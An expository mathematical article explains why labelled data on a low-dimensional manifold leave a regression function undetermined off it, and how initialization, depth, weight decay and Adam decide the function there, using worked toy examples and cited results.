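# Regression on data manifolds: why the training data leave the function undetermined elsewhere, and what chooses it

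## Why the data do not fix the function away from the manifold

Regression on data manifolds is the problem of fitting a function to labelled examples whose inputs lie on a low-dimensional surface inside a larger input space. Regression means predicting a number from a list of measurements, for example the price of a house from its size and age, or the energy of a molecule from the positions of its atoms. To fit a function, we start with a set of inputs with known answers (the targets), choose a family of candidate functions, and search the family for one whose predictions are close to the targets. The usual measure of closeness is the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between the predictions and the targets.

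A neural network that takes $d$ numbers as input is a function on the whole ambient space $\mathbb{R}^d$, so it returns an output even at points unlike any training example. Data usually occupy only a small part of that space. If an estate agent records each floor area in both square metres and square feet, each house is a point in the plane, but all the points fall on a single line because one number determines the other. Similarly, a picture from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale handwritten digits, is a point in 784 dimensions, one per pixel, but a point picked at random from that space looks like static. Such examples motivate the manifold assumption, which is that the inputs come from an unknown, low-dimensional submanifold of the ambient space. *Learning Without Training* (2026) describes this assumption as a fairly recent way around the difficulties of high dimension.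 A manifold here is a smooth curve, a smooth surface or a higher-dimensional counterpart. The data manifold, written $M$, has dimension $m$, smaller than $d$.

At each point of $M$, the tangent directions run along $M$ and span a flat space of dimension $m$. The normal directions are perpendicular to all of these and lead off $M$. *Axiomatizing Neural Networks via Pursuit of Subspaces* (2026) gives the example of a circle, where the tangent space at a point is the tangent line and the normal space is the radial line through the point. The normal derivative of a learned function is the rate at which it changes as its input moves off $M$ in a normal direction.

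This rate matters because inputs after training seldom lie exactly where the training inputs did. He, Tsai and Ward (2022), in *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space*, list noise, limits on how the training data were collected, and later drift in the data as reasons why a network meets points near $M$ but off it. For a flat $M$, they split the error at such a point into the network's error on $M$ and the change in its output between the point and its projection onto $M$. This change is at most the size of the normal derivative times the distance between the two points. Training acts directly on the first part. When the data lie exactly on $M$, the training error does not constrain the second part, which instead depends on implicit bias, the tendency of an architecture and training algorithm to reach some of the solutions that fit the data equally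 well and not others.

### The error depends only on values on the manifold

In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019) write $M$ as the image of a map $\gamma$ from the cube $[0,1]^m$ into $\mathbb{R}^d$. A point $z$ of the cube is a set of latent coordinates, and $\gamma(z)$ is the corresponding input. They assume that $\gamma$ never sends two latent points to the same input, so a target function $\tau$ on $M$ amounts to a function $\lambda = \tau\circ\gamma$ on the cube. They also assume that the inputs are generated by drawing $z$ uniformly from the cube and computing $x=\gamma(z)$, which gives a distribution of inputs $\mu$.

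Averaging any quantity over inputs drawn from $\mu$ is now the same as drawing $z$ uniformly and averaging the quantity at $\gamma(z)$, since these are the same draws. Applied to the squared error of a candidate $f$, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\,|f(x)-\tau(x)|^2 \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim U}\,|f(\gamma(z))-\lambda(z)|^2 .$$

The right-hand side depends on $f$ only through $f\circ\gamma$, that is, through its values on $M$. The uniform distribution is a convenience. A different density on the cube would weight some parts of $M$ more heavily than others, and noise in the targets would add a constant, but neither would introduce values of $f$ off $M$.

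Let $h$ be any function on $\mathbb{R}^d$ that equals zero on $M$. Then $(f+h)(\gamma(z)) = f(\gamma(z))$ for every $z$, so $f+h$ has the same error as $f$. If $f$ is a minimizer, so is $f+h$. The converse also holds under a small technical condition. Two continuous functions that both reach zero error agree wherever the data have positive density, so their difference is one of these $h$. The minimizers are therefore the functions $f+h$, where $h$ vanishes on $M$. There are many such $h$, since the product of any continuous function and the distance from $x$ to $M$ is one. Rahaman and colleagues call this set of minimizers a "vast space of degenerate solutions". They suggest that networks tend to learn its low-frequency members (the spectral bias of their title), and they name adversarial training and mixup as methods that narrow it.

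The architecture of the common ReLU network, whose units output $\max(0,u)$, does little to narrow down these functions. Such a network is a continuous function made of finitely many flat pieces. Rahaman and colleagues cite a theorem of Arora and co-workers for the converse, that every continuous piecewise-linear function can be represented by some ReLU network. We can therefore add to $f$ a tent-shaped function of any height that is nonzero only in a region $M$ does not touch. The sum is again a ReLU network, somewhat larger, with the same error as before.

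### Two small examples

STRIP has two training inputs in the plane, $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, with targets $2$ and $-2$. The model is linear, $f(x,y)=ax+by$, and the data manifold is the $x$-axis. Since $y=0$ in both examples, the predictions are $a$ and $-a$, and the mean squared error is $(a-2)^2$, which is minimized at $a=2$. The weight $b$, which is the derivative of $f$ normal to the manifold, does not appear in the error, so every value of $b$ fits the data equally well. With $a=2$, the model's prediction at $(1,\,0.5)$ is $2$ if $b=0$, $7$ if $b=10$, and $0$ if $b=-4$.

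He and colleagues treat the general version. Each input has coordinates inside a linear subspace and coordinates perpendicular to it, and for clean data the perpendicular ones are all zero. The weights on the perpendicular coordinates are therefore arbitrary, while the best weights on the inside coordinates are unique if the data spread over the whole subspace. A linear model on 784 pixels whose inputs vary in only 50 directions would have 734 arbitrary weights.

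CIRCLE has a curved manifold. The inputs $x=(x_1,x_2)$ lie on the unit circle, and the target at angle $\theta$ is $\cos\theta$, which equals $x_1$. The function $f(x)=x_1$ therefore fits perfectly. So do $x_1/\lVert x\rVert$, because $\lVert x\rVert=1$ on the circle, and $x_1+c(\lVert x\rVert^2-1)$ for any constant $c$, because the bracket is zero there. At $(1.1,0)$, just outside the circle, these functions equal $1.1$, $1$ and $1.1+0.21c$ respectively.

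| Function | Value at $(1.1,\,0)$ | Value at the centre | Normal derivative at $(1,0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1.1 | 0 | 1 |
| $x_1/\lVert x\rVert$ | 1 | undefined | 0 |
| $x_1+10(\lVert x\rVert^2-1)$ | 3.2 | −10 | 21 |

Curvature adds a constraint that STRIP lacks. Suppose a finite ReLU network matches $\cos\theta$ exactly on the whole circle. Each of its linear pieces that contains an arc of the circle must equal $x_1$ on that arc, and therefore on the whole piece, because three points that are not in line determine a linear function of two variables (constant term included). So the network equals $x_1$ right beside the circle, except possibly at finitely many points, and is undetermined only beyond those pieces. This constraint matters little in practice, because the pieces can be arbitrarily small and training stops at a small error on finitely many points, never at an exact fit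 of the whole circle. A network that misses the target by one part in a million can have any normal derivative, because piecewise-linear functions on a fine enough grid approximate $c(\lVert x\rVert^2-1)$, including its slopes, to any accuracy.

### Why more data do not close the gap

This is a different problem from having too few examples. With finitely many samples, a function can match every target and still be wrong in between, on inputs that the same source could well have produced. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) defines the standard terms. The empirical error is the error on the sample, the true risk is the expected error on a fresh draw from the same distribution, and the generalization gap is the difference between them. For a family of functions with limited flexibility, the gap provably shrinks as the sample grows.

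The error shrinks faster with more samples when the data lie on a low-dimensional manifold. *Nonparametric Regression on Low-Dimensional Manifolds using Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) cites a result of Schmidt-Hieber in which the mean squared error falls with the number of samples $n$ at the rate $n^{-2s/(2s+m)}$, where $s$ measures the smoothness of the target and $m$ is the dimension of the manifold. For a curve ($m=1$) and $s=2$, halving the error requires about 2.4 times as much data. If $m$ were instead 784, the number of dimensions of an MNIST image, the factor would be about $2\times10^{59}$. This faster rate is a large part of why the manifold assumption attracts theorists. But it depends on measuring the error only on the manifold, a condition that the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) makes explicit for the closely related question of how well networks can approximate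 a function.

When the data lie on $M$, the true risk is the left-hand side of the identity above, which is an average over $M$. An infinite sample would bring the generalization gap to zero and reveal $\tau$ at every point of $M$, but the functions $f+h$ would all still have the same risk. STRIP shows this without any statistical difficulty. Its family has only two adjustable numbers, and two million further examples on the $x$-axis would leave $b$ exactly as free as two do. A held-out test set doesn't help either if its inputs also lie on $M$.

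Practitioners call a looser form of this underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) applies the term to a training pipeline that can return many predictors that perform equally well on held-out data from the training domain. These predictors can behave very differently in use, and the paper gives examples from computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, clinical risk prediction and genomics. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) treats the problem formally. It draws both training and test data from a distribution on a manifold, and relates the degree of underspecification to the number of ways to fit the data that lead to different predictions outside the distribution. In applied cases the models score only about the same, but when the data lie exactly on a manifold, the geometry alone guarantees that functions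 that differ only away from it have exactly the same error on the data.

### Which extensions always exist

The degenerate solutions are the extensions of the target, meaning the functions on the ambient space, or on some part of it around $M$, that agree with the target on $M$. By Tietze's theorem, every continuous target on a closed set has a continuous extension. More useful results also control how fast the extension varies.

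A function is $K$-Lipschitz if its values at two points never differ by more than $K$ times the distance between them. McShane (1934), in *Extension of range of functions*, and Whitney at about the same time, showed that a real-valued $K$-Lipschitz function on any subset of a space extends to the whole space with the same $K$. The proof consists of a formula. Gutev (2024), in *On real-valued functions of Lipschitz type*, states it together with its mirror image. For a target $\tau$ on $M$ and a point $p$ anywhere,

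$$\Phi_-(p)=\sup_{x\in M}\,[\tau(x)-K\,d(x,p)],\qquad \Phi_+(p)=\inf_{x\in M}\,[\tau(x)+K\,d(x,p)].$$

The lower formula decreases from each known value at the steepest permitted slope and takes the highest result at each point. The upper formula increases from each known value at that slope and takes the lowest. Both are $K$-Lipschitz extensions, and every other $K$-Lipschitz extension lies between them. Any weighted average of the two is also a $K$-Lipschitz extension. For targets with several components, applying the same formula to each component gives a Lipschitz bound larger than $K$ by a constant factor. In Euclidean space, Kirszbraun's theorem, which *Weak limits of quasiminimizing sequences* (2020) states in an appendix, guarantees an extension with the original constant $K$.

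In CIRCLE the smallest possible constant is $K=1$. At $(1.1,0)$ the formulas then give a range of $0.9$ to $1.1$, so the linear fit $x_1$ is at the top of the permitted range. At the centre every extension with $K=1$ must be $0$, because the centre is one unit from $(1,0)$, where the value is $1$, and one unit from $(-1,0)$, where it is $-1$. A strict enough limit on the slope can therefore fix some values, but the data determine only the minimum $K$. With $K=2$ the range at the centre is $-1$ to $1$, and with $K=22$ the range at $(1.1,0)$ just reaches the $3.2$ of the third function. Ruling that function out requires a bound on the slope that comes from outside the training set.

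The constant-normal extension needs no such bound. It gives each point near $M$ the target's value at the closest point of $M$, so the function is constant along normal directions. This requires the closest point to be unique. *Estimation of Riemannian Quantities from Noisy Data via Density Derivatives* (2026) defines the reach of $M$ as the largest $r$ such that every point at distance less than $r$ from $M$ has a unique nearest point in $M$. A straight line has infinite reach, and the unit circle has reach $1$ because its centre is equally far from every point on it. Tight bends lower the reach, as do stretches of $M$ that pass close to each other. *Minimax Estimation of Distances on a Surface and Minimax Manifold Learning* (2020) notes that the reach is positive for any closed, bounded, connected manifold without edges whose curvature is well defined.

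So within the reach a constant-normal extension always exists. In CIRCLE it is $x_1/\lVert x\rVert$, because the nearest point of the circle to $x$ is $x/\lVert x\rVert$. *Minimax Estimation of Distances on a Surface and Minimax Manifold Learning* shows that within distance $h$ of a manifold of reach $r$, the map to the closest point stretches distances by at most $r/(r-h)$, so a $K$-Lipschitz target has a constant-normal extension with Lipschitz constant at most $Kr/(r-h)$. For the circle, the factor $r/(r-h)$ is about $1.1$ at $h=0.1$ and $10$ at $h=0.9$, and it grows without limit towards the centre, where the extension is undefined.

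### Why none of them is the correct one

The training data give no reason to treat any one of these extensions as the right answer, even the constant-normal extension or the smoothest one available. For example, the true function could be $x_1/\lVert x\rVert$ at every point of the plane except the centre, or it could be $x_1+10(\lVert x\rVert^2-1)$. Both equal $x_1$ on the unit circle, so if all observations fall there, the two cases produce identical data. A learning method therefore returns the same prediction at $(1.1,0)$ in both cases (or the same distribution of predictions, if it has a random element), while the true values are $1$ and $3.2$. Any single prediction is off by at least $1.1$ in one of the two cases.

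Some inputs away from the manifold have no correct output. For example, a house cannot have a floor area of both 100 square metres and 5,000 square feet, so there is no correct price for it. In other cases a correct output exists but nobody recorded it, as when all the training scans come from one machine and the hospital buys another. The training set contains no examples of such inputs in either case, so it can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

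Numerical analysts also use the constant-normal extension, and they openly treat it as a convenience. To solve equations on curved surfaces, they extend the unknown function into the surrounding space. They prefer to keep it constant along normals because ordinary derivatives in the ambient space then equal derivatives along the surface. *A Simple Embedding Method for Scalar Hyperbolic Conservation Laws on Implicit Surfaces* (2023) relies on this property. When the surface has an edge, they change the rule to suit the problem. *The Closest Point Method for Surface PDEs with General Boundary Conditions* (2025) keeps the values constant along the normal over the interior, but past the edge it continues them with the slope that the boundary condition prescribes.

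Smoothness is a more intuitive basis for choosing a function, but so far there is not much more proof to support it. Sterkenburg and colleagues examine the popular explanation that networks generalize well because training favours simple or smooth functions among those that fit the data perfectly. They know of no theorem that connects the smoothness of an individual function to its accuracy on new inputs, and they argue that the word "simplicity" makes a substantive assumption look like a familiar principle of method. They are discussing new inputs from the training distribution, where one can at least check the assumption against a test set, which is not possible off the manifold.

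Training labels off the manifold constrain the function there. He et al. describe earlier theoretical work in which the training points fill a tube around $M$, thinner than the reach of $M$, and each point is labeled with the target value of its closest point on $M$. An optimal network for such data has zero normal derivative throughout the tube. The constant-normal extension is correct there because the labels were defined that way. The slight thickness of real data may not have the same effect, since its labels need not follow that rule.

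### Two networks on one curve

So other minimizers exist, but training may never find them. An implicit bias could be strong enough to lead every run to the same extension, and then the non-uniqueness would not matter in practice. A figure in the paper by Rahaman and colleagues bears on whether this happens.

Their manifold is a flower-shaped closed curve in the plane. Its radius oscillates between $0.5$ and $1.5$ $20$ times in one trip around the curve, forming $20$ narrow petals. They run a sine wave with $200$ periods along the curve, ten to a petal, and threshold it to get a binary label. A network must predict this label from a point's two coordinates. They train the same ReLU network twice, changing only the random initial weights.

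Both networks classify the points on the curve almost perfectly. Away from the curve they differ markedly, both in their confidence and in the class they assign to whole regions of the plane. Most of those regions lie well outside the zone where a closest-point rule would give an unambiguous answer. At the bottom of the gaps between petals, the usual formula gives a radius of curvature of about $0.00125$, and the curve's reach can be no larger than this radius.

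The evidence is one picture of one pair of networks, and Rahaman and colleagues do not quantify the disagreement. The task is also classification, which constrains the networks less than regression does, because they have to agree only on which side of the threshold each point of the curve falls, and their outputs there may differ in size. Even so, the picture shows that architecture, data and training procedure together do not always lead to one extension, since the two runs shared all three and differed only in the random draw of the starting weights.

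## The view that initialization decides

The two networks trained on the flower-shaped curve differed only in their random starting weights, which suggests that those weights explain the disagreement. Before training, a network computes some random function on the whole ambient space. Training changes this function where there are data. On the view examined here, the network's output elsewhere is largely a remnant of the random function. Part of this view is a theorem when the data lie exactly on a flat manifold and the network is trained by plain gradient descent.

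### Gradient descent cannot reach the normal weights

Gradient descent moves the weights repeatedly by a small step against the gradient, which is the list of derivatives of the error with respect to each weight. Take a linear model $f(x)=w\cdot x$ and examples $(x_i,g_i)$ for $i=1,\dots,N$. The mean squared error and its gradient are

$$J(w)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N (w\cdot x_i-g_i)^2,\qquad \nabla J(w)=\frac2N\sum_{i=1}^N (w\cdot x_i-g_i)\,x_i .$$

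Each example contributes its input vector, multiplied by a number, to the gradient, so the gradient always lies in the span of the inputs. Suppose the inputs lie in a flat subspace $M$ through the origin, and let $n$ be a unit vector perpendicular to $M$. Then $n\cdot\nabla J(w)=0$, and no step changes $n\cdot w$. Since $n\cdot w$ is the derivative of $f$ in the direction $n$, training leaves the normal derivative at its initial value. The analysis by He and colleagues opens with this calculation. The result also holds for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples, because a batch gradient is still a combination of inputs.

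The same fact shows which solution training reaches. Suppose the weights converge to a perfect fit $w^*$. Any other perfect fit has the form $w^*+v$, where $v$ is perpendicular to every training input. The total movement $w^*-w(0)$ lies in the span of the inputs, so Pythagoras' theorem gives

$$\lVert w^*+v-w(0)\rVert^2=\lVert w^*-w(0)\rVert^2+\lVert v\rVert^2 .$$

Gradient descent therefore ends at the perfect fit closest to its starting point. If it starts from zero, it ends at the minimum-norm solution, the perfect fit with the smallest weights. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) credits this classical result to a 1996 work by Engl and co-workers.

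In STRIP the error is $(a-2)^2$, whose derivative is $2(a-2)$ in $a$ and zero in $b$. If training starts from $(a,b)=(0,\,0.5)$ with step size $0.1$, the first three steps take $a$ to $0.4$, $0.72$ and $0.976$. After that $a$ approaches $2$, while $b$ stays at $0.5$. The trained model has $(a,b)=(2,\,0.5)$ and predicts $2.25$ at the point $(1,\,0.5)$. Any other starting value of $b$ would also have stayed unchanged.

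In high dimensions, the leftover weights have little effect on the output in most normal directions and a large effect in one. The earlier linear model takes 784 pixels, and its inputs vary in only 50 directions. If we draw each starting weight at random with variance $1/784$, a common choice, the leftover weights in the 734 normal directions form a vector of length about $0.97$. Moving an input by a distance of 1 in a random normal direction typically changes the output by about $0.04$, while moving it the same distance along the leftover vector changes the output by about $0.97$.

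### The same argument with features

The argument needs a model that is linear in its weights, but the model need not be linear in its inputs. For CIRCLE, take the four features $1$, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $\lVert x\rVert^2$ and the model

$$f(x)=w_0+w_1x_1+w_2x_2+w_3\lVert x\rVert^2 .$$

On the unit circle, $\lVert x\rVert^2=1$, so every training example has the feature vector $(1,x_1,x_2,1)$. The first and last entries are equal, so the gradient has the same component for $w_0$ as for $w_3$. Each step therefore changes the two weights by the same amount, and $w_3-w_0$ keeps its initial value.

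To fit the target $x_1$ on the circle, the model needs $w_1=1$, $w_2=0$ and $w_0+w_3=0$. Together with the fixed difference, the last condition gives $w_3=\tfrac12\,(w_3(0)-w_0(0))$ and $w_0=-w_3$. The trained function is

$$f(x)=x_1+c\,(\lVert x\rVert^2-1),\qquad c=\tfrac12\,\bigl(w_3(0)-w_0(0)\bigr).$$

This is the family of extensions from the first section, and the starting weights determine which member training reaches. If $w_0$ starts at zero, $c$ is half the starting value of $w_3$. For instance, if $w_3$ starts at $1$ and the other weights start at zero, then $c=0.5$, the function's value at the centre is $-0.5$, and its normal derivative at $(1,0)$ is $2$.

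In general, training does not change a combination of weights that is perpendicular to the feature vectors of all the training inputs. If those inputs cover $M$ well enough, these are exactly the combinations whose functions are zero on $M$. Training then does not change any part of the starting function that is zero on $M$.

Starting from zero removes the randomness, but the result still depends on the features. In the example above, it gives $c=0$ and the function $x_1$. Suppose we add a fifth feature, $x_1\lVert x\rVert^2$, which equals $x_1$ on the circle. The weights on $x_1$ and $x_1\lVert x\rVert^2$ then grow together from zero, and each ends at $\tfrac12$. The trained function is now $\tfrac12x_1(1+\lVert x\rVert^2)$, whose normal derivative at $(1,0)$ is $2$ instead of $1$. Both functions are minimum-norm solutions for their own lists of features, and neither is the constant-normal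 extension.

### ReLU networks on flat data

A neural network learns its own features, so the argument applies directly only to its first layer. Write an input as $(x,y)$, where $x$ now holds the coordinates along a flat $M$ and $y$ the coordinates perpendicular to it. A ReLU network with one hidden layer computes

$$f(x,y)=r+\sum_j v_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a_j\cdot x+b_j\cdot y+r_j).$$

The derivative of the error with respect to $b_j$ contains $y$ as a factor, and $y=0$ for every training input. He and colleagues conclude in Lemma 3.1 that full gradient descent and SGD both leave the first-layer normal weights $b_j$ at their starting values. This holds for any number of later layers, because the first layer always receives the raw input directly. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves the same fact, though it mainly studies attacks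 along these frozen directions. The lemma requires the data manifold to be flat. The inputs of CIRCLE span the whole plane, so a ReLU network that receives $x_1$ and $x_2$ has no frozen first-layer weights there.

To illustrate the lemma, He and colleagues trained a classifier on MNIST to 98.14% test accuracy and found the direction in which the training images vary least. The variance along it is smaller than the largest variance by a factor of about $5\times10^{16}$, so the images are effectively flat in this direction. They then altered the trained first-layer weights along this direction by varying amounts and recorded the network's output for the digit 2. On the original image, the output did not change, however large the alteration. When they also moved the image in the same direction, the altered network's output began to differ from the original network's. This confirms that the training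 error does not constrain the weights along this direction. Because the experiment covers only one direction and the weights were changed by hand after training, it does not measure how much of a normal network's behaviour comes from its initialization.

The normal derivative can change during training even though the weights $b_j$ are frozen. At a point of $M$ it equals the sum of $v_jb_j$ over the hidden units that are active there, meaning those with a positive argument. Training changes the output weights $v_j$, and through $a_j$ and $r_j$ it also changes which units are active. A linear network with one hidden unit, $f(x,y)=v(ax+by)$, shows the first effect on the STRIP data. It starts with $v=1$, $a=0$ and $b=0.5$, the same function as the start $(0,\,0.5)$ above. The derivatives of the error with respect to $a$ and $v$ are $v$ and $a$ multiplied by a common factor, so with very small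 steps $v^2-a^2$ keeps its starting value of $1$. A perfect fit needs $va=2$, which gives $a\approx1.25$ and $v\approx1.60$. The normal derivative $vb$ therefore rises from $0.5$ to $0.80$ while $b$ stays at $0.5$.

He and colleagues bound the combined effect for one hidden layer. Let $e_j(x,y)$ be the change in the contribution of unit $j$ when the input moves from $(x,0)$ to $(x,y)$, and let $x$ range over the cube $\Omega=(-1,1)^m$. Then

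$$\int_\Omega e_j(x,y)^2\,dx\;\le\; v_j^2\,|b_j\cdot y|^2\,\mathrm{vol}(A_j)\;+\;\frac{C\,v_j^2\,|b_j\cdot y|^3}{3\lVert a_j\rVert},$$

where $A_j$ is the part of the cube in which the unit is active on $M$ and $C$ is the size of the largest flat slice through the cube. The first term covers points where the unit stays active, so its output shifts by $v_j\,b_j\cdot y$. The second covers a thin strip of points where the move switches the unit on.

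Their Theorem 3.1 adds these bounds over all units to limit the squared change of the whole network. The printed inequality is missing a factor equal to the number of units, which it needs in general. With $k$ identical units, the output changes $k$ times as much, so the squared change is $k^2$ times as large, but the sum of the bounds is only $k$ times as large. The correction loosens the bound, but the change is still zero when the starting weights $b_j$ are zero, and for small displacements the squared change still grows with the square of the displacement.

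For deeper networks, He and colleagues multiply the bound by the squared norms of the later weight matrices, where a matrix's norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. They point out that narrow later layers do not help. A network can pass its data through a layer with few units, but training on clean data never teaches it to discard the contribution of $y$, so that contribution passes through too.

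Their simulations used three tangent and two normal dimensions, 5,000 training points and hidden layers of 100 units. They set all the starting normal weights to a common value $\eta$, trained by SGD without weight decay, and measured the mean squared change in output at points moved off $M$ by random amounts. This change grew roughly with the square of $\eta$ and of the typical displacement, as the theory predicts. The result is direct evidence that the starting weights affect the trained network off the manifold, although the simulations used a smooth target, a flat manifold and starting weights more uniform than a real random draw.

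The other half of the linear result, that training finds the closest perfect fit, does not fully carry over to ReLU models. Lai and colleagues cite earlier work in which it fails for a single ReLU unit with only three examples in three dimensions. They prove that for models with one or two units and random data of very high dimension, gradient descent ends near the minimum-norm solution but not at it. The gap scales as $\sqrt{n/S}$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $S$ is the total variance of the inputs. With 100 examples and a million independent coordinates of variance 1, the gap is $0.01$, up to a constant. These results concern the part of the weights that training can move. The normal part keeps its starting value in all of these cases.

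### How depth changes the leftover

A deep linear network multiplies its input by $L$ weight matrices in turn. It can represent only linear functions, so the product of its matrices acts as one weight vector $w=(w_x,w_y)$, with a tangent part $w_x$ and a normal part $w_y$. With $L=1$ this is linear regression, and $w_y$ never changes. With more layers, $w_y$ does change, for the reason shown in the example with $va=2$.

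He and colleagues study the limit of very small steps, for networks whose consecutive layers start with matching sizes. They obtain one equation for the rate of change of $w_x$ and one for $w_y$. Combining the two gives a simple rule:

$$\lVert w_y(t)\rVert=\lVert w_y(0)\rVert\left(\frac{\lVert w(t)\rVert}{\lVert w(0)\rVert}\right)^{1-1/L}.$$

The first-layer part of $w_y$ is frozen, and the other $L-1$ layers multiply it by a factor that grows or shrinks with the length of $w$, so the direction of $w_y$ never changes.

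Their Theorem 2.4 states the consequence by region. If the starting weights lie beyond the solution as seen from the origin, the normal weight shrinks during training. He and colleagues call this a regularization effect. If the start lies in a region between the origin and the solution, the normal weight grows, which they call a side effect. (With several tangent dimensions, the inner region is the inside of an ellipsoid that passes through both points, extended along the normal directions, and the theorem assumes that the path of the weights does not cross its surface.) In STRIP the solution has $a=2$, so the normal weight grows from starts with $a$ between $0$ and $2$ and shrinks from starts with $a$ above $2$. The rule gives these final values of $b$:

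| Layers | Final $b$ from start $(1,\,0.5)$ | Final $b$ from start $(4,\,0.5)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.25 |

As the number of layers grows, training comes close to preserving the ratio of $b$ to $a$ and merely rescales the whole vector.

Networks usually start with outputs that are small compared with what the data require, so growth is the relevant case. A small start also protects less than it seems to. From $(0,\,0.01)$, linear regression on STRIP ends with $b=0.01$, a two-layer network with $b=0.14$, and a ten-layer network with $b=1.41$. Each layer of the ten-layer network initially multiplies its input by about $0.63$, so the product is tiny even though no single layer is. The layers must grow to fit the data, and as they grow they magnify the normal part along with the tangent part.

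*Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Laus, Parkinson and colleagues, 2025) drops the special matching condition on the layers and analyses wide deep linear networks with the usual random initialization. The task is to recover a signal of $d$ numbers from $m$ measurements, where the signals lie in an unknown $s$-dimensional subspace. The network takes the measurements as inputs, and these lie in an $s$-dimensional subspace of $\mathbb{R}^m$. Random noise in a new measurement moves it off that subspace.

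Laus and colleagues prove that a network trained without weight decay fits the clean data as closely as desired and still makes a large error on noisy measurements. For noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each measurement, the error is at least of order

$$\sigma\left(\sqrt{\frac{d(m-s)}{m}}-\sqrt{s}\right),$$

once the fit to the training data is close enough. With weight decay and enough width, they bring it down to about $\sigma\sqrt{s}$. In one of their experiments $d=200$, $m=100$ and $s=5$, for which the two expressions are $11.5\sigma$ and $2.2\sigma$. The theorem leaves constants unspecified, so these figures indicate scale only. The five-layer networks they trained in this setting showed the same pattern, with much better robustness to noise under weight decay.

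### Weight decay removes the leftover slowly

Weight decay is the simplest way to make the start irrelevant. It adds a penalty $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights to the training loss, where $\lambda>0$ is a constant chosen before training. For STRIP the loss becomes

$$(a-2)^2+\lambda(a^2+b^2).$$

Setting both derivatives to zero gives $a=2/(1+\lambda)$ and $b=0$. This is now the only minimizer, regardless of initialization, but its slope along the manifold is slightly wrong. With $\lambda=0.01$, $a$ is $1.98$ instead of $2$.

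Training brings $a$ and $b$ to their final values at very different speeds. With $\lambda=0.01$ and step size $0.1$, each step shrinks the error in $a$ by about 20% and shrinks $b$ by 0.2%. After 50 steps from $(0,\,0.5)$, $a$ has reached $1.980$, but $b$ is still $0.45$. Bringing $b$ down to $0.005$ takes about 2,300 steps. Stopping when the training error levels off would leave most of the initial value of $b$ in place.

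Laus and colleagues prove that wide deep linear networks trained by gradient descent with weight decay go through the same two phases. The network first fits the data quickly. Its response to off-subspace inputs then decays over on the order of $\log(\text{width})/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ is the weight decay strength. In one set of their experiments, $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda=10^{-4}$, so $1/(\eta\lambda)$ is 100,000 steps. Larger values of $\lambda$ removed the off-subspace response sooner but left a larger training error, about $10\lambda$ for a three-layer network.

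They also compared networks of different depths at the same $\lambda$, and the off-subspace response fell faster in deeper networks. Their theorem does not explain this advantage. Depth has the opposite effect when the initial weights are small and there is no weight decay, so whether depth raises or lowers the normal derivative depends on the penalty and the initial weights.

By the second part of Lemma 3.1, weight decay sends the first-layer normal weights of a ReLU network trained on flat data to zero. The training error has zero gradient with respect to these weights, so the penalty multiplies them by a number slightly below 1 at every step. Once they are zero, the first layer does not depend on $y$, and the network's output at $(x,y)$ is the same as at $(x,0)$. Weight decay has then selected the constant-normal extension of the function the network learned on $M$.

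He and colleagues tested this in the simulations with three tangent and two normal dimensions. Stronger weight decay reduced the change in output off the subspace but also raised both training and test loss. Accuracy therefore sets an upper limit on the useful range of $\lambda$, and the length of training sets a lower limit.

On curved data, weight decay does not always select the constant-normal extension. In CIRCLE with the features $1$, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $\lVert x\rVert^2$, it drives $w_0$ and $w_3$ to zero and leaves a function slightly smaller than $x_1$. This removes the random part, but the normal derivative at $(1,0)$ is still close to $1$.

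### Optimizers that rescale each coordinate

Many practitioners train with Adam instead of plain gradient descent. For each weight, Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Weights with small gradients therefore move about as fast as weights with large ones. If a normal direction coincides with a single input coordinate, as in STRIP, Adam leaves $b$ at its initial value, as gradient descent does, because the gradient for $b$ is exactly zero at every step and remains zero after rescaling.

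Real data subspaces are usually tilted, so each normal direction mixes many input coordinates. The tilt doesn't affect plain gradient descent. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) calls an optimizer rotation equivariant if rotating the weight space only rotates the optimizer's path, and proves that SGD has this property. *Adam Exploits $\ell_\infty$-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) proves that Adam doesn't have this property but AdaSGD, which rescales the whole gradient by its overall size, does. The trouble therefore comes from rescaling each coordinate separately, not from rescaling in general.

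If we rotate STRIP so that its two inputs are $(0.8,\,0.6)$ and $(-0.8,\,-0.6)$, and keep the targets $2$ and $-2$, the unit normal is $(-0.6,\,0.8)$. We again start with tangent weight $0$ and normal weight $0.5$, which are weights $(-0.3,\,0.4)$ in the original coordinates. The gradient is always a multiple of $(0.8,\,0.6)$, so gradient descent leaves the normal weight at $0.5$.

Adam divides out the factors $0.8$ and $0.6$, so it moves both weights by the same amount at every step, if we ignore the tiny constant that prevents division by zero. To fit the data, each weight must rise by $2/1.4\approx1.43$. The final weights are $(1.13,\,1.83)$, and the normal weight is $0.79$. Starting from zero would have given a normal weight of $0.29$, whereas the minimum-norm solution has a normal weight of zero. Normal weights can therefore change under Adam when the subspace is tilted. In this example,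 Adam keeps the full starting value and adds a shift that depends on the angle.

A smaller tilt can produce a larger shift. If the inputs lie only one degree away from the horizontal axis, Adam changes the normal weight by $1.93$ during training, almost as much as it changes the tangent weight. At a tilt of exactly zero, Adam doesn't change the normal weight at all. The constant in Adam's denominator smooths this jump, but only at angles so small that the gradient for the second weight is comparable to the constant. At 45 degrees the shift disappears again.

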